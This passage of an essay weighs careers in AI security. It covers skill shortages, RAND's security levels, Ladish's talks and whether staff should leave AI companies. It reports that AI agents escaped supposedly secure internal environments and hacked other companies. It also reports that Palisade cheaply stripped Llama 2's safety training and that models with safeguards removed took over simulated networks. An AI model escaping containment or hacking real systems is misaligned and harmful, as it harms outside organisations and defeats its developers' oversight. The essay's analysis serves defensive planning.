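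The available courses also fit that view. The effective altruist *Opportunities Board* advertised a seven-day AI security bootcamp in Las Vegas, with a deadline in June 2026, and the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* lasts four months and is mostly remote. Both are for experienced security professionals. Neither is meant to teach as much as Clinton's 18 months did, but a security engineer can evidently start working on AI problems much sooner than an ordinary engineer can start working on security.

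### Which skills are scarce

80,000 Hours reports a shortage of people across the field, most acute in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking that chips and AI systems do only what the rules allow). People who combine deep security experience with a good understanding of modern AI systems are also rare. Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached similar conclusions in a personal post, *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sources were clearly independent.

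Chaver's shortlist has five problems on it:

- protecting models, including their weights and algorithms, against theft and tampering
- controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities
- verifying what people are using large amounts of computing power for
- getting useful work from AI systems that nobody fully trusts
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs outside its developer's control

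Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these problems with catastrophic risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. Chaver considers critical infrastructure security better resourced and estimates that it has 150 to 200 contributors. Chaver reached both figures by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each worked on relevant projects. Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and says it probably missed non-public research, which could be a large omission in a field where secrecy is common.

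Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast a field of more than 25 people for 2029. The field seems to have reached that size years early, though Chaver counts people already at work, and on a somewhat different set of problems.

Chaver wants people with the skills to put ideas into use. A policy institute defines a problem, engineers turn its proposal into something that works, and companies adopt the result because somebody sells it to them or because a standard or law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for instance, used RAND's report on securing model weights in their safety policies. But outside the AI companies, few organisations do the engineering, and few technical standards are ready for legislators to use. Chaver therefore looks for mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security, and for engineers who know AI infrastructure and hardware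 in depth. People who can write standards are also in short supply, as are founders who could start the missing organisations.

Chaver takes seriously the objections that a truly superintelligent AI would get past any security, and that better security might concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike. Still, the problems on the shortlist overlap, so an engineer who finds one intractable can move to another fairly easily.

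80,000 Hours still has suggestions for beginners. They could quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a method of hardware verification or a technique in AI control. They could also join a technical fellowship such as MATS or Astra, or work at a leading research group. It advises them to start as soon as possible, and no longer includes the first few years at a mature employer that Bloomfield recommended. This route is faster but riskier. If an AI control technique stops mattering, a specialist in it has fewer other jobs to move to than a general security analyst does, and 80,000 Hours warns that work in AI security won't always stay relevant for long.

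### One engineer, three sets of advice

A software engineer might have spent three years working on ordinary web services and be interested in security, but never have had a security job.

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser would have advised her to go straight to a top security team at a company like Google, with no promise of a relevant job afterwards.

In 2023 Bloomfield would have told her to spend some evenings on practice attacks first. If she enjoyed them, she would look for a defensive security job at a technology company or a bank, without returning to university, and move to an AI company or a biosecurity group a few years later. She would have had just enough experience to join Clinton's book club. The technology mentor would have told her she could also help those organisations by remaining an engineer.

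In 2026 she has no security experience, so the advice for beginners applies to her: to choose a narrow specialism and join a fellowship or a research group, and to do both soon. The Las Vegas bootcamp and the Heron fellowship are for people further along. If she had instead spent the same three years running a cloud company's systems for training AI models, her background would be close to one of those Chaver describes as scarce, and she could reasonably apply for jobs right away.

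When an engineer starts matters as much as whose advice she follows. One who acted on the 2019 post immediately would have about seven years of security experience by late 2026, and would be the sort of mid-career recruit Chaver wants. If she had started on Bloomfield's route in early 2023, she would have between three and four years. If she starts on it now, she will be ready around 2030. Whether that is too late depends on how soon she expects dangerous AI to arrive. 80,000 Hours, which advises hurrying, assumes it will be soon. If she thinks she has ten years, Bloomfield's slower route is still the better choice, because it would teach her more and leave her with a profession if AI security did not work out.

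## The 2024 EA Global talk and how its claims have held up

Ladish spoke on the subject again in February 2024 at EA Global: Bay Area, an effective altruism conference. That July, he published a lightly edited version of the talk as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

The 2022 post had asked for "extraordinary" security without saying how much would be enough. By 2024 RAND had published an interim report with a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it can keep out. Ladish described the levels like this:

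- Level 1 is the basic protection most companies have against random attacks by individuals.
- Level 2 stops most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing.
- Level 3 stops fairly well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, such as Lapsus$, the group that robbed Nvidia.
- Level 4 stops most moderately resourced attacks by states. It might also be enough against a top state if the company is only number 400 on its list of targets.
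- Level 5 stops the most capable states even when they badly want what the company has.

Ladish's "informed guess" was that most AI labs were between levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, because the top AI companies would probably be priority targets for the top states. He expected that states had already stolen model weights or other important secrets, and his main comfort was that the models of the time were too weak for this to be catastrophic.

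### Why he thought level 5 was necessary

Two of the talk's examples are better evidence than the break-ins in the 2022 post, because in each a state attacked a victim that had strong reasons to protect itself. The first is the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on it, used that access to reach others, and stole many of the plans. China then built a similar aircraft.

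The second is the theft of 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms that Americans fill in to get a security clearance. The forms cover debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, so they are useful to a blackmailer. The CIA kept its own staff's records in a different database, but this gave some of them away, because the Chinese could infer that an American diplomat whose record was missing was a spy.

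Ladish added that the public never hears about most state attacks. Leaked NSA target lists contain many operations that nobody had disclosed, so a list of known break-ins leaves out many successful thefts.

In Ladish's view, states can compromise almost any target, but they have to choose which ones. Breaking into an up-to-date device usually takes a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered. A zero-day can cost millions of dollars to find, and each use risks exposing it. This limit helps most organisations, but it doesn't much help one whose technology a government sees as the next atomic bomb.

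Ladish also explained why aligning a model would not prevent its misuse if it were stolen. His organisation, Palisade, had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. A thief could do the same to a much more capable model.

Ladish also gave a reason for the 2022 post's weakest claim, that thieves will be less careful than the developers they rob. He expected a selection effect, because anyone under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to then follow the victim's slow safety plans. This is plausible for a company or a desperate government, but less convincing for the top states that worried him most. They steal secrets routinely, so the theft reveals little about how they would handle the model.

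### Tractable, with enough people

Ladish called this "an all-hands-on-deck moment for AI security" and described the problem as "one of the most tractable" in AI safety. Alignment may require scientific discoveries that nobody knows how to make, whereas security specialists already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware. Some new research would be necessary. For example, the security chips in modern phones protect encrypted data even when an attacker controls the rest of the device, and they would have to be adapted to guard model weights in data centres. But most of the work was to bring in good people and apply existing knowledge to a very complicated set of systems.

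This is more optimistic than his 2022 reply that securing an AI company against top states was an untested hypothesis. Nobody had tested it in between, but RAND had started working out which measures each level needs. A list of measures makes the work easier to plan and divide, but doesn't prove that the measures will keep a top state out.

Recruitment also encouraged him. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers in early 2022 to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, and the company planned to double it soon. About 100 people had come to an event at the hacking conference DEF CON. The figure of two part-timers is slightly uncertain, because a 2022 80,000 Hours podcast introduced another employee, Nova DasSarma, as the person responsible for information and computer security at Anthropic. She was the lead systems architect and also ran the company's computing, so the two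 accounts may differ only on who counted as the security team.

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 people by 2029. If "a few dozen" means about 36, Anthropic alone exceeded 25 people five years early. Doubling the team would then bring it to about 72, close to the 75 they had called only "plausible" for the whole field.

The forecast was probably too low, though the comparison slightly overstates the error. The 2019 figures were for experienced security experts in roles focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, and someone who protects Anthropic's payroll or its customers' data may never do that kind of work.

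The growth is weaker evidence about whether altruists should retrain. Clinton was already a specialist, and Ladish did not break down where the others came from. A company that can hire dozens of security staff in two years has much less trouble recruiting than Open Philanthropy did in 2018.

### Why hiring would not be enough

Ladish argued that more staff would not get the companies to level 5, because reaching it was not in their interest. They had good commercial reasons to protect valuable property, which he thought might get them to level 3, or in some cases level 4. Going further would be slow and very expensive. RAND suggested in its report that the necessary research might take as long as five years. Ladish didn't know whether this estimate was right and invited the audience to prove it wrong. He guessed, with little confidence, that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's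 total budget.

Suppose two companies each have $3 billion a year, and only one pays for level 5, leaving it $2 billion for research, computing and everything else. Its rival would have 1.5 times as much left if it spent nothing on security, but it has to buy some. If it spends a tenth of its budget on security, the ratio falls to 1.35. That is still a large competitive disadvantage for the more secure company, and Ladish expected some companies to refuse to accept it even if others did "the virtuous thing".

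Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, applies much the same reasoning to safety in general, arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on it because falling behind is too damaging.

Ladish proposed a partnership between governments and AI companies. Most of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies, but he thought governments had the best attackers, and a company can't know it has reached level 5 until someone that good has tried to get in. The professional hackers companies normally hire to test their security are less skilled than a top state's, and they can't legally plant a spy on the staff or tamper with a supplier's software. Governments can also provide armed guards to stop thieves from bypassing network security by walking out with the hard drives. And they know how to screen staff for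 spies, which employment law makes difficult for a company.

Ladish did not want governments to protect AI systems alone. He pointed out that hackers had broken into the NSA and the FBI. He also argued that government pay is too low for the best engineers, that bureaucracy slows technical work, and that officials know less than the companies about the systems they would be protecting. He had no clear plan for a partnership between governments and the companies, but said it might involve some nationalisation or government protection of the data centres.

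The danger he took most seriously was a government having exclusive control of one of the most powerful technologies ever made. He pointed to documented abuses by governments and said that any such arrangement must keep them accountable, but he didn't say how. The centralisation he argued for would make accountability harder. Having fewer AI projects would give attackers fewer targets, as he said, but it would also leave fewer independent groups able to check whoever controls the projects. A reader who fears a government monopoly more than theft could accept all his security arguments and still reject the partnership.

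### Where the companies stand in 2026

The December 2026 security reviews found that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop criminals but not reliably stop skilled government hackers, which is about level 3 by Ladish's definitions. That would be a modest improvement since early 2024 and is roughly where he expected commercial incentives to take the companies. Even level 3 may overstate OpenAI's security, given the Indian researchers' break-in that year.

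Keeping AI systems contained has emerged as a second problem, which the talk barely covered. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from "supposedly secure internal environments" and hacked other companies. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of these cases, the AI systems used basic methods, such as exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

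Competent security staff know how to prevent this. In a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *All Compute Is Food*, Ladish said companies could run risky experiments on computers with no physical connection to the internet. He thought they generally didn't yet, because it is expensive and annoying, and "no one wants to be like out there at the data center".

### Does AI replace the defenders?

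On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

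AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a head start. More important for anyone considering this career, no security team was watching the network, so the test can't show how much difference human defenders would have made. It does show that skilled attacks are becoming very cheap, which weakens the limit on states that Ladish described in 2024.

The safeguards on commercial models will not hold attackers back for long. AISI also found that recent models with downloadable weights were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

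GPT-6 Astra can take over a simulated company but still fails at the most difficult specialist work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested it on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". Given how quickly models are improving, these remaining failures are a weak basis for planning a career that will take years to begin.

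AI helps defenders too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that it lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel's maintainers had patched more than a thousand in one month. But he also warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His colleague Dave Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

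Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. The victims were mostly failing at basic security. That suggests there is plenty of work for people who can get an organisation to take well-known precautions, the skill Ladish stressed in 2019.

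AISI's own experience suggests the same. In July 2026 its engineers used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in their research platform. By October AISI was describing further changes to its test security, and the work that remained, after AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ladish expected AI to become far better than people at both attack and defence, so that security would depend on who had the best models and the most computing power. If progress was gradual, he thought people would keep an advantage in strategy for a while and could use AI agents to defend their systems, even against states. If it was very fast, he thought the agents could soon be beyond anyone's control. On this view, human defenders would direct and check the agents, but only for as long as people remained better at strategy.

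### Ladish's hopes in 2026

The podcast's host summarizes Ladish's view as being that only an international agreement to pause recursive self-improvement can keep humans in control. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Ladish himself put it a little more softly, calling it "pretty insane" to hand AI development over to AI now, though he could imagine being ready in five or ten years. He said that coordination was where "most of my hope is". He wants the United States and China to know where each other's advanced chips are and roughly what they are being used for, so that the two countries can make a deal and check that it is being kept. He thinks the monitoring is technically feasible but the politics is harder.

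This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when he was asking for people and money to secure the companies. It isn't clear whether he would still recommend a security job at an AI lab. In the talk he thanked those "working at labs right now in the trenches" and told anyone interested that it was time to start. His 2026 views don't contradict that advice, since an agreement would take time to negotiate and a stolen model could undermine it. But his newer views do make security work outside the labs look more valuable, because someone would have to build monitoring for the agreement that two hostile governments will trust.

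### Staying or leaving

In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is building its own AI and wants to recruit people like his readers.

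The appeal came a month after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed his warning. People who share the fear can therefore still disagree about whether to leave.

Bengio's argument fits a researcher better than a security engineer. A researcher's departure may make the next model come a little later or be a little worse. But when a security engineer leaves, the existing models stay on the company's servers and become easier to steal, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. This is the best reason for someone who dislikes the race to stay and guard the weights.

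But security staff can also speed up the race. If a company's safety policy requires a certain level of security before it trains or releases a more dangerous model, the staff who achieve that level also enable the company to go ahead. Good security also reassures investors and customers. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that a security job would bring wider influence over a leading project, but that hope looks weaker if Bengio is right about how little the companies' safety staff have slowed the race.

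The host of the 2022 podcast had raised a version of this problem with DasSarma. He asked whether, if nobody can reliably stop a determined state, companies should simply not train models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma agreed that this was one reason not to train them. But she thought people would build them anyway because they are so alluring, so it was important to develop tools to defend them. Noticing an attack in progress could at least keep a model contained for longer.

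Her answer is persuasive about models that other people will build whatever she does, but less persuasive about her own employer's models, because Anthropic could choose not to train them. A security engineer who accepts Bengio's argument still doesn't have to change profession, because LawZero will have its own weights to protect and the chip monitoring that Ladish wants needs people who think like attackers.
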